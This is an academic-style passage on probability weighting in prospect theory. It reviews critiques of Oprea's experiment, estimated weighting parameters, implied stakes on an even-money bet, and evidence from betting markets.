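*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, by Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu, reanalyzed Oprea's data and found that 75% of the subjects had made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median valuation of a mirror was at or close to its expected payoff, while the median valuations of gambles followed prospect theory. Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that 21% of Oprea's subjects gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

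Confused subjects can produce the pattern without any probability weighting. A subject who picks a value between $0 and $25 at random will pick $12.50 on average, which is far too much for a 10% chance of $25 and far too little for a 90% chance. If a fifth of the subjects answered like this and the rest were exactly right, the average valuations would imply weights of 0.18 and 0.82, but the medians would be unaffected.

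Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects to the use of medians. Among subjects who made no comprehension mistakes, the average valuations of mirrors still differ from the expected payoff in the direction prospect theory predicts. About 75% of the deviations are in that direction, and errors on mirrors still predict valuations of gambles. Oprea also argues that the comprehension questions were meant to teach the task, and that subjects made fewer mistakes as they worked through the questions.

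These replies do not rule out careless answers. If answers were spread evenly between $0 and $25, about 82% of the deviations for chances of 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% would be in the direction prospect theory predicts. Careless subjects would be careless about both gambles and mirrors, which would produce a correlation between their answers to the two. Even among subjects who made no comprehension mistakes, 12.4% gave incoherent answers, so some of them were probably still confused.

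Choices between two options offer a better test, because random answers then push the results toward an even split and not toward the pattern prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn reports that in such an experiment by Wu, people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when the options were gambles, but not when they were mirrors. Only about half of them took the 10% gamble, though, which is weak support for overweighting. But Oprea cites a follow-up by Vieider in which choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between gambles.

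Oprea's experiment shows that confusion or inattention can produce choices that look like probability weighting, but it cannot show how much of the weighting in other experiments has this cause. A minority of careless subjects cannot easily explain Tversky and Kahneman's results, because those were also medians. Most of their students would have to have been imprecise, as in the model of Khaw and colleagues. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea denies having rejected prospect theory and presents the experiment as evidence about what the theory describes.

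### Rank dependence and the 1992 data

Other critics accept that people's choices reveal their preferences but question the formula in cumulative prospect theory, which makes an outcome's weight depend on its rank among the possible outcomes. Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger tested this in 2020 with three-outcome gambles. They raised one payoff slightly and asked how much the lowest payoff could fall before the gamble became worse overall.

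Suppose the chances of the three payoffs are 40%, 30% and 30%, and the experimenter adds $1 to the second payoff. With b = 0.7, γ = 0.6 and value proportional to money, that payoff has a weight of 0.184 if it is the middle one and 0.296 if it is the highest. The lowest payoff has a weight of 0.462 either way. The most that people would give up from the lowest payoff in exchange for the $1 should therefore jump from 40 to 64 cents when the first payoff drops below the second. Bernheim and Sprenger found no such jump, and concluded that decision weights do not depend on rank.

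Peter Wakker and colleagues defended prospect theory by criticizing the alternative, in which each outcome's probability gets its own weight regardless of the outcome's rank. They pointed out that this was not the 1979 theory for gains either, because Kahneman and Tversky treated the lowest payoff as a sure amount and weighted only the chances of getting more. The formula also violates stochastic dominance. Under it, a fan who gives her team a 60% chance would put weights of 0.472 on winning and 0.354 on losing. If she bet one cent of her $7 bonus, she would value the resulting gamble at about $5.78, even though she would keep at least $6.99. These are good reasons to reject the formula, but they do not explain why the jump was missing.

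The dispute hardly affects the $7 bet, because changing the size of the stake never changes which outcome is better. The ranking of the outcomes matters only for the no-bet range, where the bettor switches sides. Bernheim and Sprenger's three-outcome test did not examine that case.

*Prospect Theory in Betweenness Form for Binary Lotteries* (2025) questions whether Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment contains any evidence of probability weighting. They estimated their weighting curve from gambles with two outcomes, and a theory without decision weights can produce the same valuations for such gambles. That theory belongs to a family that keeps only a weaker form of independence, called betweenness, which requires that a random mixture of two gambles never be better than both or worse than both.

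The equivalence is easy to derive for a chance p of winning X dollars, if value is proportional to money. Let c be the certainty equivalent. In the log-odds form, c/(X − c) equals b·(p/(1 − p))^γ. Raising both sides to the power 1/γ and rearranging gives

(1 − p)·c^(1/γ) = b^(1/γ)·p·(X − c)^(1/γ).

Both probabilities now appear unweighted. The left side measures the disappointment of getting nothing instead of c, and the right side measures the elation of getting X instead of c. With γ = 0.6, both grow faster than the amounts. The person's certainty equivalent is the value of c that makes the two sides equal.

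*Prospect Theory in Betweenness Form for Binary Lotteries* finds that such a model fits the 1992 data even better than prospect theory once the gambles that mix gains and losses are included. It concludes that the experiment gives no evidence of probability weighting. The algebra supports a narrower conclusion, that valuations of two-outcome gambles cannot distinguish the two theories. In a gains frame, the two theories also agree on the best stake, because they give every possible stake the same certainty equivalent.

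### What noise predicts for stakes

The noise view and the preference view predict different stakes. If a bettor with exponential utility uses her estimate as the probability, her average even-money stake follows the formula for the weighted stake in the gains frame, with (1 − γ)·μ in place of ln b, but γ and μ depend on her circumstances. Suppose θ = 0.157 and she bets on both sides of evenly matched games, so that μ = 0. If γ is 0.6, her average stake on an 80% chance is $2.65. If ten sample draws raised γ to 0.84, it would be about $3.70. The draws would not change her stake if she had a fixed weighting function, because she would already know the probability. Robson, Steiner and Kocourek (2024) derive similar shifts from time pressure, experience and how noticeable an outcome is.

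The bets she is used to should also affect her stake. If the weighting curves of Frydman and Jin's two groups applied to her bets, an extra percentage point in her chance of winning, near an even chance, would add about 15 cents to her stake if she were used to middle probabilities, but only 9 cents if she were used to extreme ones. People who regularly bet against the point spread should then change their stakes more in response to small advantages than people who mostly buy lottery tickets.

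Her stake should also vary when she faces the same bet again. Prospect theory alone predicts the same stake every time, so researchers add random errors to fit real choices. In *Decisions Under Uncertainty as Bayesian Inference on Choice Options*, the noise that makes choices inconsistent also causes the low sensitivity, so the two should occur together. The standard deviation of the estimated log odds is σ·√(γ(1 − γ)). With σ = 1.5 and γ = 0.6, her stake varies by about $2.34 around its average, ignoring the limits of $0 and $7. If people showed low sensitivity but repeated their stakes almost exactly, this version of the noise view would be wrong.

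The no-bet range may disappear. If she forms one estimate of her team's chance and gives the opponent the rest, her estimates for the two teams add up to one. With μ = 0, she treats a 60% chance as about 56% and stakes 77 cents on her team, whereas the weighted bettor with b = 0.7 stakes nothing. The range returns only if she judges each bet separately and expects most bets to lose, so that she underestimates her chance of winning whichever side she considers.

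The pure noise view, however, does not explain moderate stakes. Khaw and colleagues assume that people maximize their average wealth. At even money, such a person stakes everything whenever she estimates her chance of winning at more than one-half. With ν² = 1.5 and μ = 0, a bettor offered only her own team at a 60% chance would stake $7 about 63% of the time and otherwise nothing. Her average stake would be $4.41, though she would never stake that amount. To explain a single $3 stake, the theory must also include curved utility or imprecision in how people turn their judgments into dollar amounts.

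A riskless version of the $7 bet could distinguish between these explanations. It would pay 7 + s·(2p − 1) dollars for certain, so at p = 0.7 a $3 stake would pay $8.20 and a $7 stake $9.80. Anyone who understood this would stake everything, whatever their attitude to risk. Oprea describes a related experiment by Alejandro Martínez-Marquina, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa, in which people divided lottery tickets between two possible events. Many divided them in proportion to the probabilities instead of putting them all on the more likely event. This mistake was only about 8 percentage points more common when payment depended on which event occurred than when people received the expected value for certain.

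## What the estimated parameters imply for the size of the bet

Gabbay and colleagues took b = 0.7 and γ = 0.6 from published estimates, which vary widely, most of all for elevation. Depending on which estimates are used, a bettor in the gains frame who gives her team a 60% chance of winning should stake nothing or more than a third of her money.

### How researchers estimated the curves

Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 students to each value 56 two-outcome gambles, half with gains and half with losses, over three one-hour sessions. For each gamble, a computer showed seven sure sums between the two outcomes, and the student said whether she preferred each sum to the gamble. It then showed seven more sums around the point where she had switched. Her certainty equivalent was the midpoint between the lowest sum she accepted and the highest she rejected. If she accepted less than she had already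 turned down, the computer repeated the question.

Tversky and Kahneman then fitted a power value function and their one-parameter weighting curve to each student's answers separately. The median exponent was 0.88 (ρ = 0.12), which makes the value function almost a straight line. The median γ was only 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. In their account, most of the students' caution about likely gains therefore comes from the decision weights.

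In their 1999 paper *On the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function*, Richard Gonzalez and George Wu first estimated each participant's weighting curve without assuming a formula, then checked which formulas could have produced it. Stott reports that they rejected the one-parameter curves of Tversky and Kahneman and of Prelec, but not the log-odds form or Prelec's two-parameter curve. Their estimates for the log-odds form were b = 0.77 and γ = 0.44, with an exponent of 0.49 for the value function. Both the weighting function and the value function are more strongly curved than in the 1992 estimates.

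The largest body of evidence comes from *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (2025), in which Imai, Nunnari and colleagues pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. They treated each estimate as a noisy measurement of that study's true value and gave imprecise estimates less influence. They also estimated curvature, sensitivity and elevation jointly, because their errors tend to be correlated. The pooled mean of ρ for gains is 0.33. Mean sensitivity is 0.68, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 0.66 and 0.70. Mean elevation is 0.98, and the corresponding range is 0.95 to 1.02.

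### The implied stakes

With exponential utility and even money, the best stake is the log odds of the decision weight divided by 2θ. Measuring stakes in units of 1/(2θ) therefore lets us compare weighting curves without choosing a value for θ. If θ is 0.157, one unit is about $3.18. The table includes Prelec's one-parameter curve with α = 0.65, which is roughly midway between two earlier estimates that Stott lists, 0.74 and 0.53.

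| Weighting curve | Stake at p = 0.6 | Stake at p = 0.9 | Betting starts at p = |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (expected utility) | 0.41 | 2.20 | 0.500 |
| Tversky and Kahneman, γ = 0.61 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.646 |
| Gonzalez and Wu, b = 0.77, γ = 0.44 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.644 |
| Prelec, α = 0.65 | 0.10 | 1.34 | 0.566 |
| Imai and colleagues, b = 0.98, γ = 0.68 | 0.26 | 1.47 | 0.507 |

Every weighting curve lowers both stakes. At p = 0.9, Gonzalez and Wu's estimates cut the stake by two-thirds and the pooled means cut it by one-third. The estimates differ more at p = 0.6, where the two older sets imply no bet and the pooled means imply a stake almost two-thirds as large as without weighting.

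With the pooled means, the no-bet range runs only from 0.493 to 0.507. Even at the low end of the plausible range for mean elevation, 0.95, betting starts at 0.519. Such a bettor behaves much like an expected-utility maximizer whose θ is about one and a half times as large. She bets less on the same games, but she still bets when her team is a 60% favorite.

### Is there really a no-bet range?

A wide no-bet range requires pessimism, and the two one-parameter formulas make every inverse S pessimistic, whether or not the data support it. Prelec notes that a crossing point below one-half tends to make people more risk averse for gains. Imai and colleagues therefore left out the estimates from these two formulas, nearly half of the 812, when they estimated elevation.

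The older estimates of elevation suggest pessimism. Stott lists eight for gains, with an average of 0.65 and a maximum of 0.88, so 0.7 was a fair summary of the evidence at the time. In the larger sample, however, the median for gains is 0.99, and the middle half of the estimates for gains and losses together runs from 0.83 to 1.23.

Part of the disagreement is about how much of a person's caution to attribute to the weighting curve and how much to the value function. Tversky and Kahneman's students put a median value of $36 on an even chance of $100. This implies a clearly pessimistic weight of 0.41 for the even chance with their exponent of 0.88, but a weight of 0.50, and so no pessimism, with the pooled ρ of 0.33.

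Gambles that always pay something help separate the two explanations, because a power function curves much less between $50 and $100 than between $0 and $100. They also resemble the $7 bet, which leaves the bettor with some money unless she stakes everything. The students' median value for an even chance of $50 or $100 was $71. That value implies a weight of 0.43 with the 1992 exponent and 0.45 with the pooled ρ, so these students look pessimistic with either value function.

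Two other questions in the same experiment suggest less pessimism. Each compared two gambles with even chances, so neither option was certain. In one, students gave up $75 on the smaller gain in exchange for $101 more on the larger one, which implies a weight of 0.48 with the 1992 exponent. In the other, they wanted only $29 more to give up $30, which implies a weight of 0.55. Two medians from 25 people are weak evidence, but they suggest that much of the pessimism appears only when a sure sum is on offer. That would still matter for the $7 bet, since staking nothing leaves her with a sure $7.

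The pooled estimate of elevation has weaknesses too. Imprecise studies report high elevation more often than low elevation, which can be a sign of selective publication. Imai and colleagues think this imbalance may instead arise because elevation cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit (the highest estimate is 5.9). The case against a wide no-bet range is therefore reasonable for the average study, but a particular group of people could still have such a range.

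The evidence for low sensitivity is much stronger. About 8% of the published estimates of γ are above 1, but most of these are imprecise, and none of the underlying values is above 1 once Imai and colleagues account for this imprecision. They give a 99.2% probability that γ in a new study would be below 1, whereas their prediction for elevation includes both optimism and pessimism.

### Stakes with the estimated curvature

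So far the comparison has assumed the same risk aversion, θ, for every weighting curve. Pooled estimates for exponential utility do not provide a usable θ. Their mean is 0.05, with a 95% range from 0.00 to 0.10, and the value depends on the currency and the size of the payoffs. If the mean applied per dollar, the pooled weights would imply a stake of $2.56 at p = 0.6. A θ of 0.10 would imply $1.28, and a θ of 0.00 would imply the whole $7.

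Power utility avoids the problem of units, and over four-fifths of the estimates use it. It also fits the gains frame well, because experimenters estimated ρ for gains counted from zero, and in this frame the bettor counts her bonus the same way, ignoring her other money. The table shows the stakes given by the power utility formula with and without decision weights.

| p | Logarithmic utility, no weighting | ρ = 0.33, no weighting | ρ = 0.33, b = 0.98, γ = 0.68 |
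|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | 55% | 37% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 86% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 97% | 88% |
| 0.9 | 80% | nearly 100% | 98% |

Probability weighting lowers the stake from 55% to 37% at p = 0.6, but that is still almost twice the stake under logarithmic utility. A bettor with a ρ of 0.33 is only mildly averse to risk over gains, and this outweighs her weaker response to the probability. She stakes $2.58 on a 60% chance and $6.84 on a 90% chance.

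Her stakes also level off as p rises. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 37 percentage points to her stake, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 9. The curve is concave only if ρ is smaller than γ, and here ρ/γ is 0.49. Even then, a short stretch at the edge of the no-bet range bends upward, in this case from p = 0.507 to about 0.51. The most common value function with average parameters therefore does not produce the accelerating stakes that Gabbay and colleagues derived from exponential utility.

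Gonzalez and Wu's estimates give the opposite shape. Their exponent of 0.49 gives ρ = 0.51, which exceeds their γ of 0.44, so the stake rises at an increasing rate throughout as p increases. The bettor stakes nothing at p = 0.6, $0.76 at 0.7, $2.30 at 0.8 and $4.19 at 0.9. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, with ρ = 0.12, make the stake rise sharply from zero over a narrow range of p. She stakes nothing at p = 0.64, $3.58 at 0.7 and $6.64 at 0.8.

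The value function matters more for the size of the stake than the weighting curve does. In the middle half of the studies, the weighting parameter γ lies between 0.55 and 0.83. With the other parameters at their pooled means, this puts the stake at p = 0.6 between 30% and 45% of the bettor's money. The middle half of the power-utility estimates of ρ, for gains and losses together, runs from 0.08 to 0.51, which implies a stake from 92% down to 25%.

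### Why parameters cannot be mixed

Curvature and elevation can explain the same cautious choice, so neither estimate can be interpreted without the other. Stott reports that Gonzalez and Wu found that a higher weighting curve with a lower exponent could explain a person's choices about as well as a lower curve with a higher exponent.

Stott's own results show how large the problem can be. His 96 participants chose between gambles with nominal prizes of up to £40,000, and their median estimates were b = 1.40, γ = 0.96 and an exponent of 0.19. An elevation b above 1 means optimism, which raises the stake, but the very low exponent means strong risk aversion, which partly offsets that. Someone with all three values would stake 42% of her money at p = 0.6, not far from the 37% that the pooled means imply. She would also stake about 20% on a fair coin, whichever side she bet on. With the same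 weights but the popular exponent of 0.88, the stake on a fair coin would rise to 89%.

Even within one study, the estimated weighting curve depends on the value function. For the Tversky–Kahneman formula, Stott lists two values of γ from the 1996 study by Wu and Gonzalez: 0.71 with a power value function and 0.50 with an exponential one. With exponential utility, γ = 0.50 implies a stake of 0.38 units at p = 0.9, and betting starts at p = 0.80. Putting 0.71 into the same stake formula gives 1.31 units, and betting starts at p = 0.56, although no one estimated 0.71 together with exponential utility.

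The same caution applies to the comparison in units of 1/(2θ), because most of its weighting parameters come from studies that used power functions. The comparison shows how much a bettor with exponential utility would stake under each weighting curve, not how much the people in those studies would stake.

A sensitivity of 0.68 also means something different in each formula. At p = 0.6 it gives a stake of 0.28 units in the log-odds form with b = 1, 0.12 in Prelec's one-parameter curve and 0.05 in the Tversky–Kahneman curve. Imai and colleagues combine the sensitivities from all these formulas, arguing that the numbers are usually similar. Combining them is reasonable for deciding whether people respond too weakly to probability, but stakes on modest favorites depend on small differences near an even chance, where the formulas differ by a factor of five.

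Something other than the trade-off between curvature and elevation must account for most of the variation between studies. The trade-off would make higher curvature go with higher elevation, but across studies higher curvature goes with slightly lower elevation (a correlation of −0.14).

### The effect of the measuring method

The best predictor that Imai and colleagues found for the estimates is how the experimenter asked the question. Experimenters usually find certainty equivalents with lists of sure sums, as Tversky and Kahneman did, but others have people choose between two gambles at a time. After adjusting for other features of the studies, lists give a ρ that is 0.25 lower and a γ that is 0.17 lower than choices between two gambles do. Elevation differs little between the two methods.

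The two differences have opposite effects on the stake. Suppose the estimates from the two methods lie equally far on either side of the pooled means, so that binary choices give ρ = 0.46 and γ = 0.77, and lists give ρ = 0.21 and γ = 0.60. With b = 0.98 and p = 0.6, the bettor stakes 31% of her money using the binary-choice estimates and 49% using the list estimates. The list estimates suggest that people are less responsive to probability, but they still imply a larger stake because they also suggest less risk aversion. Changing only the weighting parameters and holding θ fixed would imply a smaller stake.

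Sensitivity is also about 0.11 lower in studies with hypothetical money than in studies with real money. Tversky and Kahneman used lists and paid a flat fee, so a γ as low as 0.61 is unsurprising.

Comparing studies cannot establish that the method caused the difference, because researchers who prefer lists may also use different subjects, payoffs or statistics. Imai and colleagues cite one experiment by Ranoua Bouchouicha and colleagues that presented identical choices in both formats and supports a causal effect. This is a problem for prospect theory, which assumes that a person's value function and decision weights do not depend on how they are measured.

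Choosing a stake differs from both methods because the bettor picks one gamble from a range. The closest category in the meta-analysis is the lottery menu, from which people choose one of several gambles. Estimates of ρ from menus are about 0.30 higher than those from binary choices. If that held for the $7 bet, a typical bettor would stake far less than the pooled means suggest. With ρ = 0.76 and γ = 0.77, for example, she would stake 19% at p = 0.6, close to the logarithmic figure. However, more than half of the 22 menu estimates come from one study, an investment task by Stephen Cheung and Lachlan Johnstone in which earnings also depended on relative skill.

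Known features of the studies, including the method, explain about half of the variation in ρ and only about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity and elevation. *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters* (2025), another version of the same work, calls the variation between studies "vast". It describes theories of imprecise perception as a promising explanation, since these predict that small details of a task should matter. The mean sensitivity is known to within about 0.02, but the next study could easily find 0.55 or 0.83, so predictions of stakes need a much wider range than the one around the pooled mean.

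### From the average to a person

More than half of the pooled estimates come from fitting one set of parameters to everybody's choices, as if a single person had made them all. The rest are means or medians of individual estimates. None of these estimates show how much people differ, and Imai and colleagues warn against using the spread between studies to measure the spread between individuals. Individual estimates rest on fewer choices, so they would vary more even if people were alike. Reanalyzing the original data would help, but many datasets no longer exist, including Tversky and Kahneman's.

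The general shape holds fairly well for individuals. In the 1992 experiment, 22 of the 25 students showed the full pattern that prospect theory predicts for likely and unlikely gains and losses. But the amounts were much less stable. When students valued the same gamble again in another session, the correlation between their two answers averaged only 0.55. By the usual interpretation, nearly half of the variation between students on any one question was noise.

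Choices between gambles are unreliable too. In most of the eight studies Stott reviews, people reversed between 10% and 30% of their choices when they faced the same pair again. In one of these studies, individual rates ranged from zero to one-half. Parameters fitted to one person's choices reflect some of this noise. Stott fitted each participant's 90 choices separately, and for five of the 96 participants the estimated elevation was too extreme to fit on a chart that ran to about 6. These people were probably not that optimistic, and a stake calculated from such an estimate would be little use.

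Some of the differences are probably real. Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) used Allais-style choices to separate probability weighting from choice set dependence, where a gamble's value depends on what else is on offer. Their statistical model sorted participants into three types, and probability weighting was the main influence for only 38% of people. An average sensitivity for the whole group would understate probability weighting for these people and overstate it for others.

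Averaging is especially misleading for the no-bet range. Suppose half of all bettors are pessimists with b = 0.7 and half are optimists with b = 1.43, so that the average of ln b is zero, and all have γ = 0.68 and θ = 0.157. A bettor with average parameters would stake nothing on a fair coin and would back any favorite, however slight. But the pessimists would refuse every bet between p = 0.37 and p = 0.63, and the optimists would each stake $1.14 on the coin. The average stake on the coin would be 57 cents, which no bettor in the group would choose.

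## What people stake, and whether it can separate weighting from risk aversion

A person who stakes little on a good bet may dislike risk, or she may give her chance of winning less weight than its probability. Even-money stakes cannot separate the two explanations. In a gains frame with b = 1, the best stake is γ·ln(p/(1 − p))/(2θ), which depends on γ and θ only through their ratio. A bettor with γ = 0.6 and θ = 0.094 therefore stakes the same amount at every probability as an expected-utility maximizer with θ = 0.157, and observing more even-money bets would not distinguish them.

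Pessimism is easier to detect, because it creates a no-bet range and smooth risk aversion does not. But the width of that range depends only on (ln b)/γ. A bettor with b = 0.7 and γ = 0.6 has about the same range as one with b = 0.55 and full sensitivity (γ = 1), so even-money bets do not reveal γ here either.

### Changing the odds breaks the tie

Someone who weights probabilities still responds in full to amounts of money, so her stakes differ from those of an expected-utility maximizer once the odds vary. Multiplying the stake formula by 1 + o gives

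(1 + o)·s* = [ln b + γ·ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln o] / θ.

The left side is the difference between what she ends with if she wins and if she loses. It rises with the log odds of winning at a rate of γ/θ and with ln o at a rate of 1/θ, so dividing the first rate by the second gives γ. The table compares the two bettors who are indistinguishable at even money.

| Chance of winning | Net odds | Expected utility, θ = 0.157 | Weighted, γ = 0.6, θ = 0.094 |
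|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | $2.70 | $2.70 |
| 80% | 1 | $4.42 | $4.42 |
| 70% | 2 | $3.27 | $4.25 |
| 80% | 0.5 | $2.94 | $0.98 |
| 20% | 4 | $0 | $1.18 |

The first three bets are enough to find γ, which is the slope of the gap between the two outcomes in log odds divided by its slope in ln o. For the expected-utility maximizer, the gap is $5.40 in the first bet, about $8.83 in the second and $9.82 in the third. From the first bet to the second, log odds rise by 0.54, and from the first to the third, ln o rises by 0.69. Both slopes are therefore $6.37, so γ is 1. The weighted bettor has the same gaps in the first two bets but a gap of $12.76 in the third. Her slopes are $6.37 and $10.62, so her γ is 0.6.

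This calculation assumes exponential utility. Under power utility, ρ replaces θ, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two outcomes, ln[(7 + o·s)/(7 − s)], replaces (1 + o)·s. An expected-utility maximizer with ρ = 2 and no other money would stake $1.46, $2.33 and $1.95 on the first three bets. An analyst who assumed exponential utility would calculate a γ of 0.76 for her and wrongly conclude that she weights probabilities.

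The odds at which a person starts to bet offer a way around this problem. With any smooth utility function, she accepts a very small bet once the net odds o exceed (1 − w(p))/w(p). At a 20% chance, the expected-utility maximizer starts betting at net odds of 4, and the weighted bettor at about 2.3. At an 80% chance, the thresholds are 0.25 and 0.44. We can calculate the weighting curve directly from these thresholds if people can stake small enough amounts.

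In a mixed frame, the thresholds also depend on loss aversion. If gains and losses share a weighting curve with b = 1, a bettor with exponential value functions accepts a tiny bet when γ times her log odds of winning, plus ln o, exceeds ln λ. Loss aversion then affects the thresholds exactly as pessimism does in the gains frame, with 1/λ in place of b. Sensitivity remains identifiable because it determines how quickly the required odds fall as the chance of winning rises.

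### Mistaken beliefs and interacting parameters

Varying the odds does not help if the observer doesn't know what the bettor believes. Suppose an expected-utility maximizer underestimates differences between teams, so that the log odds of her belief are 0.6 times the true log odds. To an observer who uses the true probabilities, her stakes will look exactly like those of someone with correct beliefs and a γ of 0.6, whatever the odds. If she also weights probabilities, the observer can infer only the product of the two effects from her stakes. Gabbay and colleagues' study of football fans has this problem as well as the even-money one, since nobody told the fans the chance of beating the spread.

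Stated probabilities remove much of this uncertainty, but the estimates can still depend on the formula. Babula and Park (2025), in *Parameter Interactions in Cumulative Prospect Theory in Relation to Probability Weighting*, had 70 students in Gdańsk choose between two lotteries at a time, with stated probabilities. Each student made 80 choices in each of two sessions a week apart, with real gains and losses of up to 100 zloty (about €23). Babula and Park then fitted several versions of prospect theory to the same choices.

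The median loss-aversion coefficient λ was 0.49 when gains and losses shared a Tversky–Kahneman weighting curve, and 0.87 when they shared a two-parameter Prelec curve. With separate Prelec curves for gains and losses, it was 1.05. Babula and Park also changed the order in which the model adds up the probabilities of losses, which in theory should not affect loss aversion. With separate Tversky–Kahneman curves, this change moved the median λ from 0.50 to 0.96. Only the version with separate Prelec curves gave nearly the same λ with either order, and it also fitted the choices best.

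The students' median sensitivity was above 1 in every version, so they did not show the usual inverse S, and they often chose the riskier lottery. Babula and Park think this happened because the students saw each lottery's result immediately after choosing it. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence about typical parameters, but it shows that changing the formula can turn apparent gain seeking into mild loss aversion for the same choices.

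### A coin that lands heads 60% of the time

Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. Most were students of economics and finance or young finance professionals. The instructions said in bold that the coin had a 60% chance of heads. On each flip, players could bet any part of their balance on either side at even money. They kept their final balance, up to a maximum. They learned the amount of the maximum, $250, only if they tried a bet that could reach it.

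The average stake was 15% of the player's balance, compared with the Kelly fraction of 20%. If these had been single bets by people who counted only the game money, 15% would fit power utility with ρ = 1.34 and no probability weighting. It would also fit ρ = 0.85 with the average weights that Imai and colleagues found. We can't distinguish between these explanations with only one probability and one set of odds.

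The players, however, had time to bet on about 300 flips, and anyone who lost her whole balance lost the chance to bet on the rest. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, a player who always staked between 10% and 20% of her balance on heads had a 95% chance of reaching the maximum. At 40%, the chance fell to about 70%. Even someone with linear utility and no probability weighting would therefore choose 15% over 40% if she knew about the maximum. Players may bet cautiously because they want to keep playing, even if they don't dislike risk.

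Play was also more erratic than the average suggests. Eighteen people bet their entire balance on a single flip, and 28% of the players went bust. Some raised their stakes after losing to try to win the money back, and others made small bets of constant size. Only 21% reached the maximum, counting anyone who finished with at least $200.

Forty-one players bet on tails at least once, and 29 did so more than five times. Neither theory can explain these bets, because heads and tails lead to the same two possible balances for any given stake, and heads gives a better chance of the larger one. Any weighting function that increases with probability therefore favors heads. The 13 players who chose tails most often were more likely to do so after a run of heads, which suggests that they thought tails was due. People may not use a probability they are told, especially when they can see earlier results.

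Neuropsychologists use the Cambridge Gambling Task, which varies the probability of winning. *Multiple Sclerosis Decreases Explicit Counterfactual Processing and Risk Taking in Decision Making* describes a version in which participants see ten red and blue boxes, guess the color of the box that hides a token, and stake between 5% and 95% of their points on the guess. In *Executive and motivational pathways to ADHD traits in the general population*, the instructions explained that the share of boxes of each color was the probability. The task cannot separate γ from θ because every bet is at even money, and it cannot reveal a no-bet range because the lowest possible stake is 5%. The computer also offers the stakes one after another, in rising or falling order, so impatient people may take an early one whatever their attitude to risk.

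### Betting markets and the favorite-longshot bias

Racetracks and sports betting sites offer a wide range of odds, and their customers risk their own money. Most research on these markets has started from prices instead of stakes, particularly from the favorite-longshot bias, the tendency of bets on unlikely winners to lose more per dollar than bets on likely ones. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) found that bets at American racetracks lost an average of about 61% on horses at odds of 100 to 1 or longer, compared with 23% for bets placed at random and 5.5% for bets on the favorite in every race.

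Either overweighting small probabilities or a taste for risk would explain why people accept such poor returns on long shots. Researchers usually assume that a typical bettor finds bets of the same size on any two horses equally attractive, and then infer her preferences from the odds. Kopřiva (2015), in *Constant Bet Size?*, shows that this assumption automatically implies that bettors love risk.

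In one of his examples, a favorite has a 90% chance of winning and pays 5 cents per dollar staked, while an underdog has a 10% chance and pays $6. On average, the bets lose 5.5% and 30%. Suppose a bettor with just $1 finds the two bets equally good. She ends with $1.05 if she backs the favorite and wins, $7 if she backs the underdog and wins, and nothing if she loses. If the utility of nothing is zero, then 0.9·u(1.05) = 0.1·u(7). The $7 must have nine times as much utility as the $1.05, although it is only 6.7 times as much money, so her utility function must curve upward somewhere between the two amounts.

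If she uses decision weights, her utility can be linear, and the same two bets are equally good to her when b = 1 and γ = 0.86. A single pair of prices therefore cannot show which account is right.

Snowberg and Wolfers tried to determine whether misperceived probabilities or love of risk better explains betting prices by studying bets on several horses at once. An exacta requires the bettor to name the first two horses in order, a quinella the first two in either order, and a trifecta the first three in order. They checked whether models that could explain the prices of ordinary bets could also explain the prices of these compound bets. The results favored misperceived probabilities.

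The result of this test may partly reflect how bettors combine the stages of a compound bet. If each of two stages has a 10% chance, the whole bet has a 1% chance. With b = 0.7 and γ = 0.6, that 1% gets a weight of 0.043, but weighting each stage separately and multiplying the weights gives 0.025. If bettors misperceive the compound chance, that is a mistaken belief, not a preference. The distortion was also milder than in most experiments. Snowberg and Wolfers estimated a Prelec parameter of 0.93 with linear utility, which turns a 1% chance into about 1.6%, compared with 8.2% for the curve with α = 0.6.

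Chiappori, Salanié and colleagues, in *From Aggregate Betting Data to Individual Risk Preferences*, used data from more than 25,000 American races and allowed bettors to have different preferences. They measured how much the odds must improve to make up for a slightly lower chance of winning. Under expected utility theory with equal bets, this compensation, in percentage terms, depends on the odds but not on the probability, while with decision weights it can depend on both. Expected utility theory fitted the races poorly even when bettors' preferences could differ, and nonlinear weighting accounted for most of the improvement in the other models. Chiappori and colleagues assumed each person bets the same amount in every race, and left open whether their method could work without that assumption.

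### What bet sizes add

Kopřiva used records from Betfair, an exchange where customers bet against each other, covering about 148,000 tennis matches, soccer matches and horse races between 2004 and 2008. He calculated an average bet size for each outcome from the total money matched and the number of bets at each price.

A larger stake on the favorite can remove the apparent love of risk. At fair odds, $90 on a 90% favorite wins $10 or loses $90, while $10 on the 10% underdog wins $90 or loses $10. Both bets have an expected profit of zero and the same variance, so in Kopřiva's analysis someone who finds them equally good is risk neutral. With equal stakes, the underdog would be much riskier.

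Kopřiva's estimates implied love of risk in all three sports when bets were assumed to be equal. With the actual average bets, the estimates of θ per pound were −0.0003 for tennis and 0.0001 for soccer, neither clearly different from zero. The estimate for horse racing was −0.0005, which still implies a slight love of risk.

Part of what he describes as a dramatic change comes from the units, because the equal-bet estimates measure θ multiplied by the size of the bet. Dividing them by the average bets of £107, £45 and £20 gives about −0.0003 for tennis and soccer and −0.00015 for horse racing. Allowing for bet size therefore changed the sign for soccer, left the tennis estimate almost the same but less precise, and made the horse-racing bettors look more fond of risk.

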